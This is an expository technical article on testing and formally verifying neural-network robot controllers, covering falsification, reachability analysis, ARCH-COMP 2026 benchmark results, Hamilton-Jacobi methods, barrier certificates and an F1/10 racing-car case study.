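# Limits of formal verification and Bayesian optimisation for testing learned robot controllers

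## What it means to test a learned robot controller

A learned robot controller is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. Engineers train the network on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The trained network contains thousands or even billions of numbers, and nobody can check it by reading them. Before such a controller works near people, somebody has to find the situations in which it fails. Researchers often propose two methods for this. Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that a model of the robot, run by this controller, never breaks a stated rule. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose each new test run, with the aim of finding a failure in few runs. Both methods are often described as promising but resource-intensive. Whether that is fair depends on which resources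 are meant and how much a result covers.

### The closed loop

A quadcopter is a small drone with four rotors. Many times a second, its controller reads the drone's height, speed, tilt and battery level and sets the speed of each rotor. The rotors move the drone, so each command affects the next reading, and the controller and robot form a closed loop. If $x_t$ is the state of the drone at step $t$ and $\pi$ is the controller, the command is $u_t = \pi(x_t)$ and the next state is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where $f$ stands for the physics. A run is one complete trial of the loop, in simulation or on hardware, from a start state to an end time. Its environment parameters are the numbers that set the conditions of the run, such as the wind or the starting height.

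A controller's errors affect the inputs it receives next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels a photo has no influence on which photo comes next. If a controller tilts a drone a degree too far, the drone drifts to a slightly unusual place, and the next reading is slightly unusual too. The training data may hold few examples like it, so the next command may be further off. If the deviation grows by 5% per step, an error of 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 steps and 17 m after 200.

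Errors can grow this way even in robots that settle down by themselves. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied networks that learn only from recordings of an expert. They assumed that the effect of any push dies away exponentially fast, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. They still found a family of tasks in which every smooth, deterministic network has errors in use that exceed the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. Their proof uses two robots with different physics and different experts, whose recordings are too alike to tell the robots apart. A network that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of one such case, they also tried sending random commands or none. The resulting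 errors were larger at first but did not accumulate, and they ended up smaller than those of all the learned controllers.

That is a worst case, and many learned controllers fly without drifting away. Simchowitz and colleagues give several ways to avoid it, including networks that issue several commands at a time, diffusion policies (which produce a command by gradually removing noise from random numbers), and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. But they also prove that for robots that are unstable by themselves, no method working from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth in the error. A tester therefore can't infer much about step 200 from a low error on the training data, and has to either run the whole control loop or reason about it as a whole.

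Average performance is also a poor guide, because it can hide rare failures. Training by trial and error typically aims at a high average reward. Say the drone earns 100 points for delivering a parcel and none for crashing. A controller that crashes once in 10,000 flights averages 99.99 points, and one that never crashes averages 100. Nobody would spot the difference on a training curve. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that rare failures are the ones left when serious testing begins, because testers usually get a mature system. They add that a failure is a whole sequence of events, so the number of sequences to consider is enormous. According to *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), such robots must often achieve failure rates below one in a million.

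### Scoring a run

Before looking for failures, a tester must define them with a specification, a precise statement of what every run must satisfy. Engineers often write specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language that combines statements about measured quantities using "and", "or" and "not" and time words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

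*Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 m whenever its battery is under 30%. This rule is equivalent to "the battery is not low, or the drone is below 3 m". Each half can be turned into a number that is positive when that half is true. These numbers are $b - 0.3$ for a battery level $b$ written as a fraction, and $3 - h$ for a height $h$ in metres. "Or" takes the larger of two numbers ("and" would take the smaller, and "not" flips the sign), so the score at any moment is $\max(b - 0.3,\ 3 - h)$. The rule must hold throughout the run, so the run's overall score, called its robustness value, is the lowest score at any moment.

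Here are two invented runs of three moments each. They differ in one environment parameter, an updraught that slows the descent in run B.

| Moment | Run A: battery, height | Run A: score | Run B: battery, height | Run B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 5.0 m | max(0.10, −2.0) = 0.10 | 40%, 5.0 m | max(0.10, −2.0) = 0.10 |
| 2 | 32%, 3.5 m | max(0.02, −0.5) = 0.02 | 32%, 4.2 m | max(0.02, −1.2) = 0.02 |
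| 3 | 28%, 2.6 m | max(−0.02, 0.4) = 0.40 | 28%, 3.4 m | max(−0.02, −0.4) = −0.02 |
| Robustness value | | **0.02** | | **−0.02** |

Run A narrowly satisfies the specification. Run B violates it and is therefore a counterexample. The updraught setting that produced Run B also counts as a counterexample, because anyone with the simulator can reproduce the run from it.

The sign of the robustness value is reliable, but its size depends on the units used. Run B scores only −0.02 although the drone is 40 cm too high, because two more percentage points of battery would have met the requirement. If the battery level is written in per cent instead of as a fraction, the same run scores −0.4. Changing the units can also reverse the order of two runs. A run C that ends at 3.1 m with 20% battery would score −0.1 in either unit, which is worse than run B's score with fractions but better than its score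 with per cent. Corso and colleagues note that quantities with large numerical values can dominate the score, and that rescaling helps only if the tester knows the range of each quantity beforehand. The choice of units therefore affects where a search guided by the score looks next.

### How far random testing goes

The obvious test is to draw environment parameters at random, run the loop many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. When no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance equals 5%. Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ gives $N \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so the bound is approximately $3/N$.

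To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At one minute each, that takes 500 hours, or about 21 days. A bound of 1 in a million takes three million runs, or nearly six years. A hundred computers running a simulator in parallel would cut the 21 days to five hours, so random testing can be practical in simulation. A single physical drone has to do the runs one after another. The tests are also likely to turn up a failure. One failure raises the bound from $3/N$ to about $4.7/N$, and once engineers retrain the network to remove that failure, the count starts again from zero because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

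The calculation also assumes that conditions occur in the test as often as they will in use. If the drone later flies over warm roofs, where updraughts are common, a bound calculated from simulations in calm air does not apply.

Random testing is even weaker at finding failures. A controller that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random runs. Ghosh and colleagues object that such a sample gives no grounds for concluding that no counterexample exists. Counting passes and failures also wastes information. It treats run A, which passed by 0.02, the same as a run that passed by a wide margin, although run A's narrow pass strongly suggests trying a little more updraught. Bayesian optimisation uses this information by fitting a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the robustness values seen so far.

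### Proving and searching

Choosing runs cleverly is still falsification, which means searching for a counterexample, whereas formal verification tries to prove that none exists. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) remark in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, that the two problems differ logically by a single negation. In practice, their requirements are very different.

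A proof about the drone would cover every permitted starting height, battery level and wind at once, including combinations that no tester would have thought of. Such a proof requires the physics $f$ written as equations and access to the inner workings of the network, and many tools accept only certain types of network. The tools often work by pushing whole sets of states through the equations step by step. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have mostly shown this to succeed on small simulated robots with accurate, deterministic models. Size is a serious obstacle. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) concludes that, for controllers built on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, calculating all the states they can lead to does not scale easily, so analysts have to depend heavily on testing.

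Falsification needs much less. A simulator that accepts environment parameters and returns a run is enough, and the network can be of any type or size because the tester doesn't have to look inside it. This is why Corso and colleagues say that such black-box testing is often the only feasible option for large systems. The result is also easy to check by replaying the counterexample and watching the drone break the rule. If the run took place in a simulator, though, the physical drone may behave differently under the same conditions, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap. A proof has the same weakness, since a controller proven safe using equations that leave out gusts can still climb past 3 m in a gust.

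Five hundred runs without a violation do not prove that the controller would avoid one in an untested run. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) stresses that any confidence gained from such runs depends on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover the real ones.

Neither a failed safety proof nor a search that finds no failures settles whether a controller is safe, but the failed proof is easier to misread. Corso and colleagues write that formal verification can find failures where they exist and prove their absence where they do not, which is true for a model with finitely many states, given enough computing time. A drone's height and speed vary continuously, however, and the exact reachable set, all the states the control loop can get into from the permitted starts, usually cannot be computed. Tools instead compute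 an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state but may also contain others. If this larger set contains no forbidden states, the proof is complete. If it contains a forbidden state, such as a height of 3.05 m with 28% battery, the calculation doesn't show whether the drone can actually reach that state.

The literature blurs the distinction between testing and formal verification. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses "formal verification" for a testing method that yields a lower bound on the probability that the actual system meets its specification. Ghosh and colleagues likewise say that their search can verify a controller, but that conclusion rests on assumptions about how smoothly the quantities in the specification vary with the environment parameters. Both results are useful, but neither proves from the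 robot's equations that every permitted run is safe.

### Four kinds of cost

"Promising but costly" runs together at least four expenses, and the two methods do not share them equally.

Testing a learned controller is limited partly by how difficult each run is to carry out. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) combines simulators of differing accuracy because the most accurate ones need so much computing. *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (Akella, Rosolia and Ames, 2021) describes direct testing on hardware as often costly, difficult or impractical. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that ethics and law forbid systematic tests in which a robot may hurt someone, and that simulators are least trustworthy for these rare, catastrophic failures. Formal verification avoids these difficulties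 because a proof needs no runs, although checking that the equations fit the robot may require some.

Bayesian optimisation aims to reduce the number of runs rather than the time or money each run takes. This helps most when runs are slow or expensive. In a simulator that finishes a run in a hundredth of a second, 30,000 random runs take five minutes, so reducing their number saves little time.

Testing also takes computation outside the runs. Bayesian optimisation has to update its statistical model and choose the next run. Nearly all the work in formal verification is computation of this kind, and *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* warns that complicated environments can make it prohibitive even offline, with no deadline.

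Finally, proofs and test campaigns may have to be repeated, because each covers one network on one robot under one set of assumptions. Retraining the network, fitting a heavier battery or moving the drone to a windier site can mean that the old result no longer applies. A runtime monitor, a check that runs alongside the controller, can catch some of these changes, but it does not re-establish the result.

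The total time for a testing campaign is the number of repetitions, times the number of runs in each, times the duration of a run and the computing that goes with it. Suppose a search needs 200 simulated runs of one minute each, with ten seconds of computing after every run. The search takes just under four hours, so a team that retrains its controller every night could repeat it every night. The same search on a physical drone that needs fifteen minutes between flights for a fresh battery and an inspection takes 53 hours, by which time the team has retrained the controller twice.

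## Benchmark controllers: how reachability proofs work and what they cost

Every year, developers run their verification tools on a shared set of problems in a friendly competition at ARCH, a workshop on verifying systems that combine software with physical motion. One category, AINNCS, covers vehicles and robots controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of equations for the physics, a trained network, a set of permitted starting states and a specification.

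### One proof, step by step

In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, one car follows another. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The front car brakes suddenly, and for the next 5 seconds the gap must not fall below 10 m plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 s. At 30 m/s, the minimum gap is 52 m. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the rear car's acceleration ten times a second. Its inputs are the gap, the rear car's speed, the difference between the two cars' speeds and two fixed settings.

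The proof begins with a set of possible starting states. The front car is between 90 and 110 m along the road and travels at 32.0 to 32.2 m/s. The rear car is at 10 to 11 m and travels at 30.0 to 30.2 m/s. Neither is accelerating yet. These ranges form a six-dimensional box, and the gap between the cars is 79 to 100 m.

The tool then works out which commands the network could issue anywhere in this box. In a common design, a neuron multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. For example, a neuron might compute $\max(0,\ d - 2v - 20)$ from the gap $d$ and the rear car's speed $v$. The total is lowest at a gap of 79 m and a speed of 30.2 m/s, where it is −1.4, and highest at 100 m and 30.0 m/s, where it is 20, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 20. The tool passes these bounds to the next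 layer, and so on until the last layer gives a range for the commanded acceleration. Suppose this range is −1 to 1 m/s².

The tool next bounds the cars' motion over a tenth of a second. It has to include the states between two commands, because the cars could in principle get too close then. Most algorithms do this in two stages, as Zhang and Yap (2026) explain in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*. The first stage proposes a large box and computes how far the equations could carry the cars if they stayed inside it. If the result also lies inside the box, the box contains every state the cars can reach during the step. If not, the algorithm tries another box or a shorter step. The second stage computes a tighter box for the end of the step. Here the gap at the end of the step is between about 79.2 and 100.2 m, and the rear car's speed is between 29.99 and 30.21 m/s.

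Finally, the tool checks the generous box against the forbidden states. No state in the box has a gap near 52 m, so the specification holds for this tenth of a second. The tighter box then becomes the start set for the next round, and the proof is complete after 50 such rounds.

All four tools verify this benchmark in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds on a 64-core server. The fastest, immrax, simplifies the problem by assuming that the network reacts continuously instead of ten times a second. The benchmark itself is easy. Under its equations, a rear car that ignored the braking and held its speed would still be about 67 m behind after 5 seconds, so the computed boxes can be many metres too wide without overlapping the forbidden states.

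### Why the computed set swells

Other benchmarks leave less room for error, and there the boxes themselves become a problem. Suppose the true set of states is a square and each step of the dynamics rotates it by 45 degrees. Any oscillating system has a similar rotation, because a graph of its speed against its position goes round in a loop. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as wide as the original square. The next step rotates this whole box, including the corners that no real state can reach, so the next box is wider by another factor of 1.41. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area, although the true set has not grown.

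This is the wrapping effect, and *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) shows that it can make the calculation fail even for a system in which every run settles to a single point. If each step also shrinks the square by 10%, then after ten steps the true set is about a third as wide as at the start, but the computed box is 11 times as wide and still growing. A tool using boxes would therefore fail to prove that this system stays within bounds.

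Boxes also lose the connection between quantities. In the cruise control example, the network might brake harder when the gap is short. A box records only that the gap is between 79 and 100 m and the command between −1 and 1 m/s². The next step has to allow for the shortest gap together with the weakest braking, even if the two never occur together. This error, too, feeds into the next round. Feedback keeps a controlled system stable, so a calculation that omits how the command depends on the state is liable to lose that stability.

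Zhang and Yap write that, as far as they know, existing algorithms for this kind of calculation do not let users choose an error bound in advance, and that developers rarely prove that the algorithms will finish. If one does finish, its answer is correct. Zhang and Yap's own algorithm finishes and meets a chosen error bound, provided that the equations have a solution from every starting state, but they designed it for differential equations in general, not for networks in a control loop.

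### Better shapes and smaller pieces

One remedy is to use shapes that can be rotated without adding error, such as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of arrows. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) defines it as every point reached from the centre by adding each arrow multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. A square needs two arrows, one horizontal and one vertical. Rotating the square rotates the arrows, so ten rotations add no error. But whenever the physics or the network bends the set, the tool has to add arrows to cover the bend. The list gets longer at every step, and the tool keeps it manageable by merging arrows, which makes the set larger.

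Taylor models keep a formula instead of a shape. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial plus an interval that is certain to contain the polynomial's error. The polynomial usually expresses the current state in terms of the start state. For example, rotation by 45 degrees turns the horizontal coordinate into $0.71x - 0.71y$. The tool can substitute such formulas into each other step after step without drawing a box. The formulas also preserve the connection between quantities such as the gap and the command, because both are expressed in the same start values.

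The error intervals still grow. When the tool multiplies two Taylor models with polynomials $p_1$, $p_2$ and error intervals $I_1$, $I_2$, the error interval of the product is

$$I = \mathrm{Int}(p_1)\,I_2 + \mathrm{Int}(p_2)\,I_1 + I_1 I_2,$$

where $\mathrm{Int}(p)$ is a range containing all the values of $p$. If both polynomials range from 0 to 3 and both errors are at most 0.01, the product can be wrong by 0.06. Higher-degree polynomials have smaller errors to begin with, but they are long. A polynomial of degree 5 has 126 coefficients if the start state has four variables and 6,188 if it has twelve, and the tool needs one polynomial for every state variable. *Offline and Online Use of Interval and Set-Based Approaches for Control* (2023) adds that combining Taylor models with fresh sensor readings is expensive on a running system. It recommends zonotopes and ellipsoids as a compromise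 that gives up a little precision for a large saving in computation.

Star sets are designed for ReLU networks. They resemble zonotopes, but the multipliers of the arrows may have to satisfy extra inequalities. A tool can therefore cut a star set exactly along the line where a neuron's total changes sign. The neuron outputs zero on one side of the cut and its total unchanged on the other, so neither piece needs approximation. But every cut can double the number of pieces.

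Tools often use one kind of set for the network and another for the physics. NNV, for example, uses star sets for the network and relies on CORA, another of the tools, for the physics. Translating between the two can lose the connection between state and command again. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) avoids this by giving each arrow a label that it keeps all the way round the control loop. The labels also show which start variables contribute to the looseness, and so where it is worth splitting the start set.

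Cutting up the start set works with any shape, because curves are nearly straight over a small enough region and fewer neurons switch on or off within it. Each extra dimension to cut multiplies the number of sub-proofs. The quadrotor benchmark has twelve state variables, six of which (three for position and three for velocity) can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Cutting each of those six ranges into ten parts produces a million sub-proofs.

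CROWN-Reach proved this benchmark with far fewer boxes, by cutting three of the dimensions into eight parts each and a fourth into two. The resulting 1,024 sub-proofs took 58 minutes in total, even with many running in parallel. At the same rate, a million would take 39 days. JuliaReach failed on the full start set but succeeded when each of the six ranges was a hundred times narrower. Covering the full set would take $100^6$, or a trillion, boxes of that size. CORA, which uses a curved version of zonotopes, needed 33 seconds, so the choice of shape can evidently matter more than computing power.

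### What the tools proved in 2026

The table shows some of the 2026 results from Sasaki and colleagues. Times are for a completed proof. The table omits the fourth tool, immrax, which has reported results for only six problem instances.

| Benchmark | State variables | Layers × neurons | Duration and commands | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s, 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
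| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s, 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s, 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s, 40 | not proved | none reported | not proved |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to a benchmark's difficulty. Docking has only four and its physics is nearly linear, yet no team in this competition has proved that it meets its specification, a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues blame the limit's curved shape. The start set adds to the difficulty. At its corner nearest the target, the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an over-approximation that is off by 7 millimetres per second already includes forbidden states. When the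 JuliaReach team halved the range of starting velocities, the proof succeeded in 7 seconds. On the full start set, CORA's computed set grew explosively, although its simulated runs looked stable.

CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, also has four state variables. Its controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which makes 500 rounds instead of 50. Only CORA produced a proof, and only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the starting set's original volume.

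The two navigation rows are more encouraging. Both networks are the same size and steer a simplified robot past an obstacle to a goal. The developers trained one on individual states, as usual, and the other on whole sets of states, adjusting the weights to suit the entire set. Training on sets cut CORA's proof time from nearly seven minutes to 2.3 seconds, and JuliaReach, which failed on the first network, completed a proof for the second. Anyone who expects to verify a controller can therefore save a lot of computation by training it with verification in mind, but this doesn't help with a network that somebody else has already trained.

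The tools can also prove that a controller violates its specification. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one violates the specification, it encloses that run in a computed set to rule out rounding errors. In this way, three of the tools showed that the airplane benchmark, which has twelve state variables, violates its specification, each in less than 7 seconds. None of them had to compute the full reachable set, because one bad run is enough proof.

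A few verdicts are for a slightly different problem from the one the benchmark specifies. The benchmark for an aircraft collision-avoidance system requires a proof that covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools' results cover only a pilot who follows a fixed rule, such as always picking the middle option. In the single pendulum benchmark, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the controller correct when it issues 20 commands a second. immrax assumed that the controller reacts continuously, and found a run that violates the specification. These results don't contradict each other because the two closed loops are different, but anyone who read only the verdicts would think that one tool was wrong.

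The times leave out manual setup. The CORA team tuned its settings for every benchmark, and the JuliaReach team chose by hand how to divide the start sets, for instance into 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 boxes for a double pendulum. After retraining, a controller may need different settings. The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas some motion planners have millions of neurons. Between 2025 and 2026 the list of proved and unproved instances hardly changed, although JuliaReach became two to four times as fast on several of them. Xu and colleagues likewise judged in 2025 that progress on high-dimensional systems and long durations remained limited, mainly because the networks are nonlinear.

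All these calculations took place before any robot moved. A quadrotor that had to complete such a proof between commands would have a tenth of a second to do it.

### Working backwards on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability covers the state space with a fixed grid instead of tracking a shape that moves through it. For each grid point, it computes one number that measures how close the robot would come to failure in the worst case if it started there.

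The calculation starts from a function $l(x)$ that is positive for acceptable states and zero or negative for failures, much like the score inside a robustness value. For an aircraft that must stay within 10 m of a runway's centreline, $l$ can be 10 minus its distance from the line in metres. The value $V(x,t)$ is the lowest $l$ that occurs between time $t$ and the end time $T$, in the worst case. At the end no time is left, so $V(x,T) = l(x)$. The computer then works backwards in small time steps $\Delta t$:

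$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Big\{\, l(x),\ \min_{d}\, V\big(x + \Delta t\, f(x,\pi(x),d),\ t+\Delta t\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes, $\pi$ is the controller, and $d$ is a disturbance such as wind. The value of a state is the lower of its own score and the worst value a disturbance can cause one step later.

Suppose the aircraft is 8 m from the centreline and the wind can push it outwards by 1 m every second whatever the controller does. Its score is 2. Its value is 1 with one second left and 0 with two seconds left, so in two seconds the wind can force a failure even though the aircraft is still on the runway. The states with a value of zero or less form the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which the worst disturbance leads to failure. If all the permitted starting states lie outside the tube, the controller is safe until time $T$.

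This method does not wrap the reachable states in a new box at each step, so the wrapping effect does not arise. It can represent a tube of any shape, however nonlinear the physics is. But the grid becomes too large as dimensions are added. With 100 points per dimension and 4 bytes per number, three dimensions take 4 MB of memory, four take 400 MB, and six take 4 TB. The quadrotor's twelve dimensions would take 4 trillion TB, and the computer would have to update every number at each time step.

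Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to replace the grid. The network takes a state and a time and outputs an estimate of $V$. Training picks states at random and adjusts the weights until the estimates satisfy the backward equation at those states. A network with six state variables, three hidden layers and 512 neurons per layer has about 530,000 weights, which take up about 2 MB instead of 4 TB. The guarantee is lost, however, because a small average error on the training states puts no limit on the error between them, so the network may assign a positive value to a state from which the robot crashes. Someone then has to verify the value network itself or test it on sampled runs, and sampling gives a statistical result instead of a proof.

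### Controllers that misjudge their own position

The cruise control proof assumes that the network receives the exact gap and speed. Real controllers work from estimates, which may come from a camera and another neural network. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) extends the grid method to this case. The method gives the controller the true state plus an error $e$, and assumes that at every moment $e$ takes the most harmful value within given bounds. The controller, sensor and estimator then form a single closed loop whose only outside inputs are the error and the disturbance, and the backward calculation works as before.

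Their first case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a one-line formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Each calculation uses a grid with 101 points in each of the state's three dimensions and takes at most 2 seconds on a graphics card. To set the error bounds, Lin and colleagues ran the camera network on test images from a flight simulator. They could prove the aircraft safe from its start state with bounds that covered 99.68% of the observed errors. With bounds covering 99.7%, the worst errors could push it off the runway, though other settings of the steering formula prevented this.

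The proof uses measured bounds on the camera network's errors instead of analysing the network itself. This makes the proof quick, but the result depends on the test images as much as on the mathematics. If the camera delivered ten images a second and the errors were independent, nearly half of all 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the 99.68% bounds. One such error would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof does not cover a run that contains one.

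The second case does use a neural network controller. A rover inspired by a NASA concept for driving through the lunar night steers around obstacles at 1 m/s. While its headlights are off, the bound on its position error grows by 10 cm per second in each direction. Switching on the lights resets the error but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues computed the range of commands the network could issue at each point of a 100-million-point grid covering three state variables and time. This took about 30 minutes on a graphics card, while the backward calculation took only 20 seconds. From the results, they derived a rule for switching on the lights just early enough to stay safe.

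They also compared the method with random testing, using the conventional controller that the network had learned to imitate. At every grid point they simulated 10,000 runs with random estimation errors. These runs missed many of the starting points from which the worst errors lead to a collision. Random errors tend to cancel out over time, while the dangerous sequences of errors push steadily in one direction. An operator who considers only random errors realistic will find the proof too pessimistic, but random runs understate the risk from a camera that is consistently wrong in a certain light.

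A third experiment compares the grid with set propagation in NNV, for a rover with one obstacle and a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. NNV's set of dangerous starts had 1.9 times the volume of the grid's after half a second, and 3.2 times after 2.5 seconds. NNV followed its documented procedure, which draws a new box at each step, so the larger volumes reflect the wrapping effect. Without the boxes, the ratio after one second fell only from 2.4 to 2.0, and the number of pieces soon grew too large for the computation to continue. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 seconds on a graphics card.

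The developers of the grid method made this comparison on a three-dimensional problem, the kind on which grids work best. The grid result is also a numerical approximation, with points up to 20 cm apart, so its boundary may be slightly wrong in either direction. NNV's sets are too large, but by design they include every reachable state.

### Certificates instead of reachable sets

A third approach finds a set of safe states that the system can't leave, which avoids computing reachable sets. Take a system with one state variable, $x_{k+1} = 0.8\,x_k + w_k$, where the disturbance $w_k$ is at most 0.1 in size. The state starts between −1 and 1 and must never go beyond 1.5 in either direction. If $|x_k| \le 1$, then $|x_{k+1}| \le 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$. The state therefore always stays between −1 and 1, within the limit of 1.5.

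The function $B(x) = |x| - 1$ is a barrier function here. It is at most zero on all the permitted starts and positive on all the forbidden states, and no step can take it from zero or below to above zero. A Lyapunov function is used similarly to prove that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step. Without the disturbance, $|x|$ is a Lyapunov function for this example, since it shrinks by 20% at each step.

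Such certificates scale better because the tool checks only one step, over the whole region of interest. No error builds up from round to round, there is no grid to store, and the result has no time limit. For a neural controller, the tool must still bound the network's output across that region, which is hard if the region or the network is large. Developers also have to find the function first, often by training a second network. If the training fails, it remains unclear whether the controller is unsafe or the search missed a function that exists.

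Each type of certificate also proves only one kind of property. A barrier function shows that the robot avoids certain states, and a Lyapunov function shows that it approaches a target. Neither directly proves that a quadrotor reaches a given height within 5 seconds. Lin and colleagues point out that one type of barrier function for controllers with uncertain state estimates may not exist if the estimation error is too large.

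### What the complexity theorems imply

People often cite two mathematical results to argue that verification is hopeless. The first concerns the problem of deciding whether a single pass through a ReLU network can take any input in one set to an output in another, where both sets are described by linear inequalities. Katz and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in the proof, according to *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024). No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If a suitable input exists, it is easy to check by running the network. A safety proof has to show that no such input exists, and there is no known check for this that is always short.

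The theorem describes the worst case. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with 100 of them has up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations to consider. But within a small set of inputs, most neurons may stay either on or off. If only ten can switch, 1,024 combinations remain. The theorem doesn't establish how close a particular controller is to the worst case, so the proofs for the cruise controller, which took seconds, don't contradict it.

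The second result concerns the closed loop over an unlimited number of steps. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU controller and robot, whether the robot will ever reach a given set of states. The "robot" in their proof simply takes the network's output as its next state, so the result doesn't depend on complicated physics. The state consists of a line number in a program and the values of two counters. Each pass through the network executes one line, which may add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Such programs can carry out any computation, so an algorithm that could always predict whether the loop reaches the line "stop" would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The result holds even with six hidden layers and a single start state. Earlier work had shown that reachability is also undecidable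 for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with abrupt switches, even when no network is involved and the motion is very simple.

The construction needs unlimited time, exact arithmetic and counters that can grow forever, but all 12 ARCH benchmarks have a time limit. If the number of steps is fixed, the controller is a ReLU network and the robot's physics is piecewise linear, a tool can in principle compute the reachable set exactly as a finite collection of polyhedra. The question then always has a computable answer, although the collection may be too large to compute in practice.

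Even without a time limit, finding failures is easier than proving safety. Schilling and Zimmermann show that, for a class of robots that includes those switching between several linear rules, a search will eventually find a violation if one exists, but may run for ever if none does. A proof may still be possible for an individual controller. For example, the barrier function above proves its system safe for all time in one line of arithmetic.

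## A small racing car: a proof about a model and the behaviour of the machine

The ARCH benchmarks consist entirely of equations, so there is no physical machine to check a proof against. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) proved that several neural networks steer a model of a small racing car safely round a corner. They also ran the networks on the car itself, which hit the wall in many of the runs.

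### The car and its task

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car built for an autonomous racing competition. It can reach 40 mph, but Ivanov and colleagues fixed the throttle to give about 2.4 m/s, the pace of a slow jog. The network controlled only the steering. The track was a corridor with 90-degree right turns. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), which reuses the task in simulation, gives the corridor's width as 1.5 m.

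The only sensor in the study was a LiDAR, a laser range finder that sends out rays and measures the distance to whatever each ray hits. A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. The network received some of these distances ten times a second and each time returned a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. It never received the car's position or speed, which the benchmark controllers get directly.

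A run lasts 7 seconds, long enough for the car to reach top speed, take the first turn and get roughly to the middle of the next corridor. The car may start anywhere within a 20 cm wide range in the middle of the corridor, and it must never come within 30 cm of a wall. The robustness value of a run is therefore the car's smallest distance from a wall, minus 30 cm.

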